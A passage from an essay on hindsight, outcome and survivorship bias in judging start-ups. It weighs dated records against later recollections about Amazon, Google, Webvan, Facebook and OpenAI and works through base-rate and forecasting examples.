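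Regression to the mean may also explain some of the difference. An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one when chance affects both. People answered the survey while they were trying to start a business, which is probably when they were most hopeful, so a second answer would tend to be lower.

Founders who succeeded would make a useful comparison. If hindsight bias caused the shift, they should remember being more confident than they said they were at the time, whereas forgetting and regression should lower the odds they remember too. Cassar and Craig expect hindsight bias among successful founders, but add that these founders might remember lower odds because that makes the achievement look more like their own work. The study therefore doesn't show whether founders of famous companies exaggerate how sure they were.

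The sample also consisted of ordinary new businesses rather than technology companies seeking venture capital. These were serious attempts, since 92% of the founders had put in their own money and 41% had worked on the business full-time at some point. A technology founder who has pitched to dozens of investors may remember her forecast better because she repeated it often, or she may remember the pitch instead of what she believed.

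### Nothing to correct

After giving up, 86.4% of the founders thought they would have a better chance with another start-up than with the last, and 1.5% thought they would have a worse one. Almost 39% said they would "most certainly" be involved in another, and fewer than 2% said they never would be again.

Cassar and Craig argue that misremembered forecasts help explain this optimism. Suppose a founder starts three unrelated businesses, gives each an 80% chance of success, and sees all three fail. If her forecasts were right, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so she has good reason to distrust them. But if she remembers giving each business a 50% chance, the probability of three failures is 12.5%, and she can blame bad luck. Because she doesn't remember being overconfident, she may give her fourth business an 80% chance too.

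The study shows that founders misremember, but it doesn't test whether those who misremember most make worse forecasts later. Expecting better odds the next time can also be reasonable, since someone who has spent a year trying to open a restaurant knows more about restaurants. The founders may even have become more cautious, because they first gave their own start-up a 77.3% chance and later gave a similar one 61.3%. But the survey hadn't asked about similar start-ups at the beginning, and people often rate their own chances above those of others.

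Bukszar and Connolly studied hindsight bias in strategic business decisions in *Hindsight bias and strategic choice* (1988). Cassar and Craig cite their caution that the bias is likely to persist even when people receive clear warnings and work on a restructured task.

### Financial advisers and bankers

Investors make forecasts more often than founders, so they have more chances to learn from mistakes. Monti and Legrenzi (2009), in *Investment Decision-Making and Hindsight Bias*, tested the memories of 35 financial advisers from an Italian bank and 25 graduate students in economics and finance. The participants read an article about an imaginary economy, estimated the probabilities of four scenarios for growth and inflation, and predicted the returns on shares, bonds and property. Two weeks later, they tried to recall their answers. A randomly chosen test group first read how the economy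 had developed.

In the test group, 65% of the advisers and 45% of the students showed hindsight bias. Monti and Legrenzi illustrate the effect with someone who estimates 45, learns that the true figure is 65, and remembers having said 53, so she thinks she was wrong by 12 rather than 20. Among the advisers who showed the bias, larger forecasting errors went with larger memory errors, with a correlation of 0.92. Some correlation is unsurprising, because a bad forecast leaves more room for memory to move towards the truth, but it means that these advisers were least accurate in remembering the mistakes most worth remembering.

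The higher rate among the professionals is weaker evidence. If the groups were of equal size, only about 30 people learned the outcome, and a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Monti and Legrenzi suggest that the advisers' rate was higher because they had a stronger wish to appear right. They don't report how often people in the control group, who had learned nothing new, misremembered in the same direction.

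Investors who forget how wrong their forecasts were may also underestimate risk. Suppose an investor expects a share to rise by 5% and it falls by 15%, a surprise of 20 percentage points. If she later remembers expecting a fall of 5%, the surprise shrinks to 10 points and the share seems less volatile than it is. Biais and Weber modeled this idea mathematically in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* (2009). In an experiment with 66 students, they found that hindsight bias reduced estimates of volatility.

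Biais and Weber also tested 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased bankers performed worse, even after allowing for differences in experience, overconfidence and other factors. In a passage quoted in Steven Sears's *The Indomitable Investor*, they argue that biased traders hold losing investments for too long because they don't recognise that their view of the market was wrong. The bankers' results show only that bias and poor performance are correlated, though this explanation is plausible. Poor performance could also lead to bias, since bankers who perform badly may have more errors that they would like to forget.

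An investor who checks her record from memory also has to remember the results correctly. *Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2024) describes experiments in which people remembered more good results and fewer bad ones than their chosen investments had produced. They then became too optimistic about those investments and reinvested too much in them.

None of these studies compares venture investors' recorded forecasts with their later memories of them. Venture investors often wait many years for a result, and meanwhile they hear a great deal about the companies they backed or turned down. This could make their memories worse than the advisers' were after two weeks, but the founders' results do not support the assumption that errors keep growing with time.

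### Blaming an investor for bad luck

An investor who remembers her forecast perfectly can still misjudge her decision because of outcome bias. Baron and Hershey first tested for this bias with medical cases such as the heart operation. Participants might suspect that the doctor in those cases knew more than the description said, so they also tested simple gambles.

A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they gave the decision an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, their rating still depended on the gamble he turned down. They gave the decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. An investor who declines a company that later becomes famous is like the man who turned down a winning gamble, since everyone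 can see what she missed.

Outcomes also affect whom people trust with later decisions. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. In two of the four versions, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching was sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many more. When both cards were red, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and only one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 less willing, although this classmate had made the better decision.

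People who invest in a venture fund because of its past successes may be making the same mistake. They have a better excuse than the students, though, because they rarely know what the managers knew when choosing each company.

Few people seem to notice the bias in themselves. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in their first experiment whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no but still rated decisions higher when the outcomes were good. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successful cases.

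*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication with 692 people, found a larger effect than the original experiment in the heart operation case. On the original scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the patient lived and 0.68 when he died. Each participant saw only one ending, whereas those in the original experiment saw both and often repeated their earlier rating. Most participants in the replication thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a death (0.96).

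Remembering forecasts better might not remove outcome bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that outcome bias and hindsight bias independently affect how people evaluate decisions. An investor could look up her old note, see that she gave a company a 3% chance of success and that the price made it worth buying, and still feel foolish because it failed. Baron and Hershey tested only judgements of other people's decisions, but suspected that people judge their own the same way, becoming smug after good luck and blaming themselves after bad luck.

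## What did early judges say about companies that became famous?

People misremember forecasts, so the best evidence of what someone thought of a young company is a dated record. Most well-known stories about technology companies are recollections by people who had known for years how the companies turned out. Surviving documents from the time support some of these stories and contradict others.

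### Amazon's first million dollars

Jeff Bezos says he warned Amazon's first investors that they would probably lose their money. In an interview on the Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos* page, he recalls telling his parents that there was a 70% chance they would lose everything they put in. He put an ordinary start-up's chance of succeeding at all at about 10%, so he thought he was being optimistic in giving himself "triple the normal odds". Smith (2025), in *I had to take 60 meetings*, reports that in 2024 Bezos said he had given all his early investors this warning, and added that the real odds were probably worse.

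The remaining 30% was the chance that investors wouldn't lose their money, which is a much lower bar than becoming one of the world's most valuable companies. Hindsight bias would lead a successful founder to remember more confidence than he had, so it doesn't explain Bezos's modest figure. But founders may also have a reason to remember low odds, since succeeding against them makes a better story and, as Cassar and Craig suggested, a more impressive achievement.

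Bezos remembers the fundraising accurately. Amazon's *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997), filed before the company went public, lists 23 buyers who paid a total of $1,007,000 for shares between December 1995 and May 1996. Two were relatives of Bezos and one was a director, which leaves 20 outsiders. Bezos usually says there were about 20 investors, though he said 22 in a 2013 interview quoted by GeekWire. He also remembers selling 20% of the company, and the share counts in the filing come to just under 20%.

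The filing doesn't list the people who refused. Bezos remembers approaching about 60 people, and Smith says 40 refused, which may just be 60 minus the 20 who invested. If the figures are right, one person in three said yes. That seems high for an internet bookshop, since Bezos says everyone's first question was what the internet was. The investors were individuals who put in about $50,000 each, and he says venture capital firms were "totally uninterested".

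One of the 23 was Tom Alberg, a Seattle lawyer and telecommunications executive. Alberg kept the 47-page business plan that Bezos sent him in April 1995, and he describes it in *There at the Beginning* (2021). In the plan, Bezos expected to take the company public in five years, with annual sales of $65 million, a pre-tax profit of $4.6 million and a value of $90 million to $130 million. In 2000 Amazon had sales of $2.7 billion and a loss of $1.4 billion, and it ended the year worth about $5 billion. Although Bezos was writing to attract investors, he underestimated sales by a factor of about 40.

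Two of the refusals that Alberg describes had very different reasons. A small group of investors had asked him to look at Amazon for them, and he told them that both Bezos and the internet were "for real". They offered to invest if Bezos would value the company at $4 million instead of about $5.2 million, but he wouldn't. They evidently thought Amazon was worth backing at a slightly lower price, so their refusal is weak evidence of how likely they thought it was to succeed. A venture fund turned Bezos down because it wrongly predicted that Barnes & Noble, then the dominant American bookseller, would win once it opened its own website.

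Haggling over $1.2 million was reasonable, though it looks absurd now. A group that always paid $5.2 million for companies it considered worth $4 million would overpay by 30% each time, and most of those companies would never succeed as Amazon did.

Alberg waited too. Amazon's website opened in July 1995 and took orders worth $14,792 in its second week. In August Alberg promised $50,000, on condition that Bezos first found the rest of the $1 million, because he had seen start-ups fail for lack of money. If everyone had set the same condition, Amazon might have run out of money, and nobody would now be asking who had passed up the chance to invest. Alberg told GeekWire that he had "some instinct this could be relatively big", but he doesn't claim to have foreseen what Amazon became.

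The venture capital firms soon changed their minds. In June 1996 Kleiner Perkins, one of the best known, paid $8 million for Amazon shares, at about seven times the price Alberg and the others had paid. By then the firm could see that Amazon had sales of $875,000 in the first three months of the year, compared with $511,000 in all of 1995.

### Google before and after it was a company

In the popular story, the search company Excite turned down a chance to buy Google for $750,000 in 1999 (Weintraub, 2010, *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999*). Levy's *In the Plex* describes a different, earlier deal, using emails that Google co-founder Larry Page sent to the investor Vinod Khosla in January 1997.

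Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin were then doctoral students at Stanford University, and their search engine was a research project called BackRub. Page proposed that Excite buy the technology and employ him for seven months to install it. He would then return to his studies. He wanted $1.6 million, including $700,000 in Excite shares and $300,000 for Stanford. Khosla, who had funded Excite, made a tentative counteroffer of $750,000, but the two sides never made a deal.

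Page predicted that BackRub would raise Excite's traffic by 10% and bring in another $130,000 a day in advertising. At that rate, Excite would have earned back the $1.6 million price in less than two weeks. Excite refused, either because it didn't believe the forecast or for another reason.

The people involved remember different reasons why the deal with Excite failed. Scott Hassan, a programmer who worked with Page, told Levy that BackRub gave much better results when they ran the two search engines side by side at a meeting. He says this upset George Bell, Excite's chief executive, because Excite earned its money from people who stayed on its site, and a very good search engine would send them away. Bell called this "baloney" in an interview with the Internet History Podcast. He remembers several weeks of tests with hundreds of common searches, in which Excite's staff saw little difference.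 He says the deal failed because Page insisted that Excite replace its own search technology with his, which would have alienated Excite's engineers.

In each man's account, his own side behaved sensibly. Bell places the talks around 1998, so he may be remembering a later round or combining several meetings. The emails show what Page asked for in January 1997, but not why Excite refused. In both accounts, Excite was deciding whether the technology suited its own business. Page wasn't offering Excite an independent Google, and Excite didn't have to estimate what one would be worth.

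Others also saw little value in the technology. According to Levy, Yahoo and the owner of the search engine AltaVista declined to license it. Jon Kleinberg at IBM and Robin Li at a subsidiary of Dow Jones had independently thought of ranking web pages by the links pointing to them, but neither employer did much with the idea. But when Page and Brin decided to start a company in 1998, Andy Bechtolsheim, a founder of Sun Microsystems, offered them $100,000 after a short demonstration.

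The other famous refusal comes from Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture firm that publishes a humorous "anti-portfolio" of successful companies it turned down. Xconomy's *Real VCs Aren't Afraid to Cry* quotes the entry on Google. A college friend of David Cowan, a Bessemer partner, had rented her garage to Page and Brin, and in 1999 and 2000 she wanted him to meet the "really smart Stanford students" who were building a search engine there. Cowan asked her how he could leave the house without going near the garage.

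The dates don't fit the story well. By June 1999 Google had an office in Palo Alto and $25 million from two leading venture firms, so for at least part of this period Cowan wasn't avoiding two unknown students in a garage. He also never looked at the search engine, so his refusal shows how he rationed his attention, as any investor with too many introductions must, but not what he would have thought of the evidence.

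Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins invested $25 million in Google in 1999. The Next Web's *Google's Very First Press Release* (2009) reprints the announcement of 7 June 1999, in which Sequoia's Michael Moritz said that Google "should become the gold standard for search on the Internet". The release also gave traffic growth as 50% a month. Investors praise their new companies in press releases, so the price they paid is better evidence of what they thought. InternetNews' *Google Gets Backing From Heavy Hitters*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the two firms received nearly 40% of Google for their money, which valued the company at a little over $60 million. Few others were paying attention, and Cybercultural's *Google in 1999* describes "only a sprinkling of reporters" at the press conference.

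Excite evaluated a student project with an asking price, and more than two years later Sequoia evaluated a company with an office, a staff and rapidly growing traffic.

### Webvan, backed by the same investor

When Moritz joined Google's board in June 1999, he was already a director of Webvan, an online grocery delivery company. The press release announcing Google's funding lists his other boards, including Yahoo and two online shops, eToys and PlanetRx. In the same release, Sequoia described Webvan, eToys and PlanetRx as "best of breed" internet companies. This praise was recorded at the time, but Sequoia owned shares in all three companies.

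Many other people agreed about Webvan. In September 1999 George Shaheen left his job as head of Andersen Consulting, one of the world's largest consulting firms, to run it. Webvan raised about $375 million by selling shares to the public that November. At the end of the first day's trading, the company was valued at around $8 billion, more than a hundred times the value that Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins had put on Google five months earlier.

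Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001, after eToys and PlanetRx had collapsed earlier that year. People now tend to say that Webvan was bound to fail because groceries earn thin profits and it built expensive warehouses before it had enough customers. Investors in 1999 knew about the thin profits, but they could also point to an enormous market of people who shop every week. Heavy losses alone didn't distinguish the failures from the successes either, since Amazon lost $1.4 billion in 2000. If Amazon had closed the following year, people would probably explain its failure much as they explain Webvan's.

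Moritz backed both Google and Webvan, so his support for Google isn't enough to show that he could tell which companies would succeed. Backing Webvan as well doesn't mean he chose badly, because Sequoia's gain on Google would cover the losses from many failed investments.

### Facebook and Friendster

The best-known refusal of Facebook also comes from Bessemer's list. Newcomer's *The Anti-Portfolio*, a profile of the firm, quotes the entry. In the summer of 2004, Bessemer partner Jeremy Levine spent a weekend at a corporate retreat dodging Eduardo Saverin, a Harvard student and co-founder of Facebook. When Saverin finally cornered him in a lunch queue, Levine replied, "Kid haven't you heard of Friendster? Move on. It's over!"

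The comparison with Friendster was reasonable because both sites let people create a profile and link it to their friends' profiles. Friendster had opened to the public about a year before Facebook, quickly attracted millions of members, and raised money from the leading venture firms Kleiner Perkins and Benchmark. Facebook had launched in February 2004 and admitted only students at certain universities. People want to join the network their friends already use, so an investor had good reason to favour the larger one.

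Levine's "It's over" could mean that Friendster had already won. But by the summer of 2004 Friendster's pages were loading slowly and many of its members were moving to a newer site, MySpace, so he might have meant that social networks were a passing fashion. The two forecasts are wrong in different ways, and a one-line joke written years later isn't enough evidence to tell which one he made, or whether he used those words at all.

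Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, invested $500,000 in Facebook that same summer. He probably saw much more evidence than Levine, who heard a student's pitch while waiting for lunch. Levine later backed LinkedIn, Yelp and Pinterest, so the story poorly represents his judgement of internet companies, even if it is true.

### How far Bessemer's list can be trusted

Bessemer wrote its list for amusement, so the entries are not a reliable record of what was said. According to Newcomer, Cowan proposed the list during the internet stock boom as a way to stand out from rival firms, and some of his partners thought it was a horrible idea. Parabanking (2013) reprints the introduction, in which Bessemer says it sometimes refused a company as "a conscious act of generosity" to a younger firm that needed a billion dollars.

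The jokes also obscure the different reasons for the refusals. Xconomy quotes the entry on eBay, in which Cowan rejected the business itself, dismissing a market for stamps, coins and comic books as a "no-brainer pass". The entry on Intel records only that Bessemer never quite settled on terms with one of the founders. Signal v. Noise's *The Anti-Portfolio* (2005) quotes the entry on Apple, in which a partner called the company "outrageously expensive" at $60 million. He was wrong about the price, but he may have expected Apple to do well.

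Bessemer's emails and memos from the time are better evidence, and Newcomer quotes several. In August 2012 Brian Armstrong asked Ethan Kurzweil of Bessemer what would persuade him to invest in Coinbase, a new company for trading bitcoin. Kurzweil replied that nothing Armstrong could say would change his mind. Coinbase was too early for Bessemer, which rarely backed companies at that stage unless it already had a theory about their market, and it had none about bitcoin. Kurzweil was applying a rule about which companies to consider and did not predict that Coinbase would fail.

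Investors who chose a winner could be almost as wrong about its size as those who refused one. Bessemer backed Shopify, which makes software for online shops. In an October 2010 memo, two of the firm's investors set out possible sale values that ranged from nothing to $400 million. Shopify was worth $1.27 billion when it went public in 2015, more than three times their best case, and $193 billion when Newcomer wrote the profile.

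The list's most serious weakness is that it includes only refused companies that later became "tremendously successful", and none that Bessemer was right to refuse. According to Newcomer's profile, the junior analyst who first contacted Shopify spoke to about 900 companies in two years, and Bessemer had invested in none of them by the time she left. If the 1.9% base rate for funded start-ups applied to those 900, about 17 would reach the $500 million mark. A firm that refused all 900 could fill a page with those mistakes and still have been right about the other 883 or so. Without a count of the sound refusals, readers can't tell whether Bessemer missed more winners than an average firm.

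Whether a company counts as successful depends on when someone judges it. Techdirt's *Bessemer's Anti-Portfolio*, a short post from August 2000, names Intel, Apple, FedEx, eBay and Exodus among the companies Bessemer turned down. Exodus Communications ran data centres that housed other companies' websites, and in 2000 it was one of the great successes of the internet boom. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2001. A reader in August 2000 would have thought Bessemer foolish to turn Exodus down, but by the end of 2001 the same decision, based on the same evidence, might have looked lucky.

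An early investor in Exodus would have made a fortune by selling in 2000 but lost almost everything by holding the shares until the bankruptcy. Whether refusing to invest was a mistake therefore depends on when the investor would have sold, as well as on what became of the company.

### OpenAI and a forecast of zero

The clearest dated forecast about any of these companies is an email that Elon Musk sent to the leaders of OpenAI on 26 December 2018. Musk had co-founded and donated to OpenAI, which began in late 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and later made ChatGPT. In the email, he put its chance of being relevant beside Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He added that raising several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

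In his email, Musk gave OpenAI no chance of success without billions of dollars, but people who retell the story tend to leave out that condition. The email doesn't include estimates of the chance that OpenAI would raise the money or the chance that it would succeed if it did. Someone who put those chances at one in five and one in two would give OpenAI a 10% chance overall, rather than none.

The condition also stopped holding within months. OpenAI's timeline records that in March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that July. By March 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using its free products. OpenAI's success therefore doesn't show that Musk was wrong, because he was talking about an OpenAI without such resources.

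His earlier emails are easier to fault. In early February 2018 he forwarded a message proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, and called it "exactly right". Its writer argued that profits from self-driving cars could pay for the research, and saw no other way to reach lasting funding on Google's scale within ten years. Musk added that even with Tesla, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small but not zero. Microsoft's investment the next year showed that OpenAI could raise large sums without Tesla, though it was far from Google's scale.

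Musk also had an interest in the answer. OpenAI (2024) says that in late 2017 he wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that he suggested the merger with Tesla after the others refused. The Decoder quotes his warning in early 2018 that OpenAI was on a "path to certain failure relative to Google". He may have believed this, but forecasting failure under the existing plan also supported his own. By December he had left and intended to build a competitor inside Tesla.

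OpenAI isn't a neutral source on this either. It published the first batch of emails in response to Musk's lawsuit against it, and it chose which ones to include (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). OpenAI's statement says Musk put its probability of success at zero around the time he left, in February 2018, but the email with the explicit 0% came ten months later and had a condition attached. The emails are therefore better evidence than either side's summary of them.

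A record that later emerged from the lawsuit shows Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making a similar point about money. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails quotes his view on 1 October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars. Altman wanted OpenAI to succeed, so his agreement suggests that Musk's condition was more than a negotiating tactic. But a chief executive who hopes to raise billions also has a reason to say he needs them. The two men seem to have differed mainly over whether OpenAI could find the money on its own.

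### Neither obvious nor invisible

These companies' success wasn't obvious to informed people at the start. If it had been, Bezos could have sold a fifth of Amazon for far more than $1 million, and Page wouldn't have offered his technology to Excite for $1.6 million so he could go back to his doctorate. The modest forecasts of founders and backers are stronger evidence than the refusals, because they knew the companies best and had good reason to be hopeful.

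Few of the refusals were forecasts of failure, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Cowan never looked at Google, one group of investors wanted a lower price for Amazon, and Excite was considering a licence. The clearest mistaken forecast is the venture fund's belief that Barnes & Noble would beat Amazon. Levine's remark about Friendster may be another, if the story is accurate.

Some early investors did see promise in these companies. Twenty outsiders bought shares in Amazon when it had sold very few books, and Bechtolsheim backed Google before it had a bank account. They thought the companies were worth investing in, but not necessarily that they were likely to succeed.

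Neither group's decisions about these companies show how good its judgement was. Someone who refused every start-up would have turned down Amazon, Google, Facebook and OpenAI, but would have been right about 98% of the time by the $500 million measure. Someone who backed every start-up would have owned all four, along with Webvan and thousands of other failures. Both could tell impressive stories about their decisions without having any ability to tell good companies from bad ones. Comparing real investors requires their decisions about all the companies they considered, including forgotten ones.

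| Company | Who judged, and when | What they could see | What they said or did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, 1995 | His own plan and rapid growth in internet use | Gave investors a 70% chance of losing their money | Later recollection |
| Amazon | A small investment group, May 1995 | Bezos's pitch and Alberg's opinion, before the site opened | Refused at $5.2 million, would have paid $4 million | Later recollection by Alberg |
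| Amazon | 23 buyers, December 1995 to May 1996 | A working site with early sales | Paid $1,007,000 | Dated record (1997 filing) |
| Google | Excite, probably 1997 | A Stanford research project and side-by-side tests | Refused to buy the technology | Page's offer is in dated emails; the reasons for refusal are conflicting recollections |
| Google | David Cowan of Bessemer, 1999 or 2000 | Only a friend's description | Avoided meeting the founders | Later recollection, told as a joke |
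| Google | Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, June 1999 | A working company with fast-growing traffic | Invested $25 million and predicted a "gold standard" | Dated record (press release) |
| Webvan | Sequoia, June 1999 | Inside knowledge, through a seat on the board | Called it "best of breed" | Dated record (press release) |
| Facebook | Jeremy Levine of Bessemer, summer 2004 | A student's pitch, with Friendster already much larger | "Move on. It's over!" | Later recollection, told as a joke |
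| OpenAI | Elon Musk, December 2018 | Inside knowledge as a co-founder who had left | 0% chance of relevance without a dramatic change | Dated record (email) |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, October 2020 | Inside knowledge as chief executive | No way to match DeepMind without many billions | Dated record (court exhibit) |

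## Why do the early signs of success look so clear afterwards?

Books about successful technology companies tend to mention early signs that the company was special, such as a determined founder or enthusiastic first users. These signs may well have been present, but a writer who starts with the winners learns only what share of them had determined founders. An investor who has just met a determined founder needs to know what share of companies with such founders succeed, which is a very different number when success is rare.

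### Determined founders in 1,000 start-ups

At the 1.9% base rate for funded American companies, 19 of 1,000 start-ups succeed and 981 don't. In a hypothetical case, 60% of the winners have determined founders, compared with 30% of the rest. These two percentages are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for real ones.

| | Succeed | Don't succeed | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
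| Determined founders | 11 | 294 | 3.7% |
| Other founders | 8 | 687 | 1.1% |

(The last column uses the unrounded numbers.)

A writer who interviews only the 19 winners will meet many determined founders, and may conclude that determination explains their success. An investor who backs only determined founders will do better than one who picks at random, but about 96 in 100 of her companies still won't become winners.

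The general rule uses odds:

odds of success with the trait = odds of success overall × (share of winners with the trait ÷ share of the rest with the trait)

Here the odds of success start at 19 to 981, or about 1 to 52. Determined founders are twice as common among the winners (60%) as among the other companies (30%), so having one doubles the odds to about 1 to 26. An investor can learn the 60% figure from success stories, but it is useless without the 30% figure. If 60% of the other companies also had determined founders, meeting one would not change the odds.

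For a trait to make success as likely as failure, it would have to be about 52 times as common among winners as among other companies. If 60% of winners had it, only about 1.2% of the others could. It is hard to think of any trait visible at a company's founding that comes close to that ratio.

An investor can combine several signs. Five independent signs, each as informative as determination, would multiply the odds of success by 32 and raise the probability to about 38%. But only one or two of the 19 winners would show all five, so an investor who insisted on all of them would miss nearly every winner. Real signs also overlap. Determined founders are probably better at finding enthusiastic users, so the second sign adds less information than it would if the two were independent.

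Comparing winners with failures helps, as long as the reader remembers the proportions of each. Someone who studied 19 winners and 19 failures would find about 11 determined founders in the first group and six in the second. In that sample, about two-thirds of the companies with determined founders succeeded. The trait is exactly as informative as before, but the base rate of success has risen from 1.9% to 50%.

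### The companies nobody writes about

Survivorship bias makes the 30% hard to find. Companies that close stop giving interviews, and few people write books about them. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, management researcher Jerker Denrell (2003) argues that companies have the same problem when they try to learn from each other, because the companies they can observe are the survivors of a population that has lost a large fraction of its members. This can make risky practices look good even when they don't improve performance.

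Suppose 500 cautious companies each earn 5% a year, and 500 bold ones each bet everything on a single product. Half of the bold companies earn 25%, and the other half lose 15% and close. Bold companies also earn 5% on average, so boldness makes no difference overall. But among the 750 survivors, bold companies earn 25% and cautious ones earn 5%, and the 250 most profitable companies are all bold. If the unlucky half had lost 35% instead, boldness would have been harmful on average, but the survivors would look the same.

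Founders take risks when they drop out of university, put their savings into one idea or refuse an early offer for the company. Readers hear about the founder who refused to sell and became a billionaire, but rarely about one who refused a similar offer and went bankrupt.

Bold practices may still work, but studying only the companies that survived can't show whether they do. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell conceded that accepting his argument isn't enough to reveal what causes success. Companies differ in too many ways, and chance affects them all.

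### Cisco before and after its fall

Adding failed companies to the sample would not be enough if people describe them differently from successful ones. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business that even when we know as much about a failed company as about a successful one, we tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't.

Phil Rosenzweig's book *The Halo Effect* (2007) is about this problem. He uses the term for people's tendency to let an overall impression shape their specific judgements. The American Management Association's *Blinded by the halo effect* describes an experiment from the book in which a researcher gave groups a task and then told some, at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. People who were told they had done well rated their groups higher on things like cohesion and communication.

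Rosenzweig's best-known business example is Cisco, which makes equipment for computer networks. In the 1990s people admired its attention to customers, its skill at absorbing the companies it bought and its control of costs. Kay, reviewing the book, recounts how they reversed all of these judgements from the middle of 2000, though nobody was claiming that the company had changed. They said Cisco was cavalier with its customers, was a sprawl of unrelated businesses and had systems that failed to give managers the information they needed.

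According to Collins in *Assessing business performance*, Cisco's market value peaked in March 2000 and held up until September, while *Fortune* and other magazines kept praising its chief executive and operations. By April 2001 the company had lost more than $400 billion in market value. In May *Fortune* wrote that Cisco's prowess had been false as well as exaggerated.

Some of this may have been ordinary learning. *Fortune* complained, among other things, that Cisco had signed long-term contracts at the wrong time, and a slump shows how much such contracts can cost. But falling sales are weak evidence of how politely a company treated its customers two years earlier. McKinsey Quarterly concluded that Cisco "really had not changed much", and gave the Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB as a second case. People praised ABB's risk-taking culture and charismatic chief executive when the company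 did well, then called the culture chaotic and the same man arrogant when it did badly.

The halo effect could produce the whole table of determined founders by itself. Suppose that 40% of founders are determined, whether or not they succeed, and a researcher interviews their colleagues after the results are known. Winners' colleagues remember persistence as determination, which raises the winners' figure to 60%. The other founders' colleagues remember some of it as stubbornness, which lowers their figure to 30%. The researcher would then report that determination is twice as common among winners, even though it makes no difference to success. Rosenzweig makes the same point about ratings of strategy and leadership in Canadian HR Reporter's *Does success breed engaged employees or do engaged staff lead to success?* These ratings can't explain a company's performance because they are shaped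 by it. A researcher would have to measure determination before anyone knew which companies had won.

### The person who called it

Hindsight also makes people who predicted a great success look like good forecasters. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Christina Fang used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters to argue that these people may deserve less trust than other forecasters, because correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

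Extreme outcomes are rare, so a sensible forecaster seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often. When one happens, the people who predicted it therefore include many who overreact to signals in general.

Suppose new products sell 100,000 copies on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. Each forecaster runs a market test whose errors have the same standard deviation, and both sales and errors follow a bell curve. Half of the variation in test results is then error, so the best forecast is halfway between the average and the test result. If the test result is 160,000, a careful forecaster predicts 130,000, while an excitable forecaster believes the test and predicts 160,000.

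If a product sells 160,000 copies, the chance that the excitable forecaster predicted at least 150,000 is about 69%, compared with 2% for the careful one. Yet across all products, the excitable forecaster's typical error is 20,000 copies and the careful one's is about 14,000. The excitable forecaster predicts sales of 150,000 or more for about 4% of products, and only about one in ten of those sells that many. A magazine that profiles whoever predicted the hit will therefore usually profile the worse forecaster.

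The example leaves out people who know more. Suppose a third forecaster has a much better test, with a standard deviation of only 5,000. This forecaster would have predicted sales of at least 150,000 about nine times in ten, and has the smallest typical error of the three. A bold prediction that comes true is a bad sign about the forecaster only if excitable forecasters greatly outnumber well-informed ones. That depends on how much anyone can know in advance, which may differ between inflation and internet start-ups.

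Denrell and Fang's data concern inflation and interest rates. They used three years of experts' quarterly forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the most accurate forecasters overall stayed closest to conventional wisdom. Forecasters who had made one or two spectacular contrarian predictions were wrong more often than right, but people regarded them as the real sages.

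A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations objected that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that he had never seen the measure of accuracy used. The first objection is more worrying, because three years is only a dozen quarters, and forecasters who stay near the consensus tend to look good in a period without a crisis. The laboratory experiments help because their results don't depend on what the economy did in those years.

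According to Warwick Business School, Denrell extends the argument to entrepreneurs who make it big, whose success was "probably just down to luck". Forecasts of inflation are not enough evidence for that claim. Forecasting and investing are also different skills, since an investor who overrates every company she meets may still own part of the next Google.

### "The meeting at which Google began"

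Missing companies and judgements that change to fit the result can make early signs look clearer than they were, and so can a perfectly accurate description of the past, if it includes what happened later. The philosopher Arthur Danto made this argument about history in the 1960s. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it all down.

The Chronicler's record would still lack some of the most ordinary sentences in history books, those that describe one event by referring to a later one. Danto called these "narrative sentences", and *What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, goes through his examples. In 1618 the Chronicler could record that rebels in Prague had thrown officials out of a window, but could not write "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody yet knew that the war would last thirty years. Nor could anyone present at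 Isaac Newton's birth have recorded the birth of a famous scientist.

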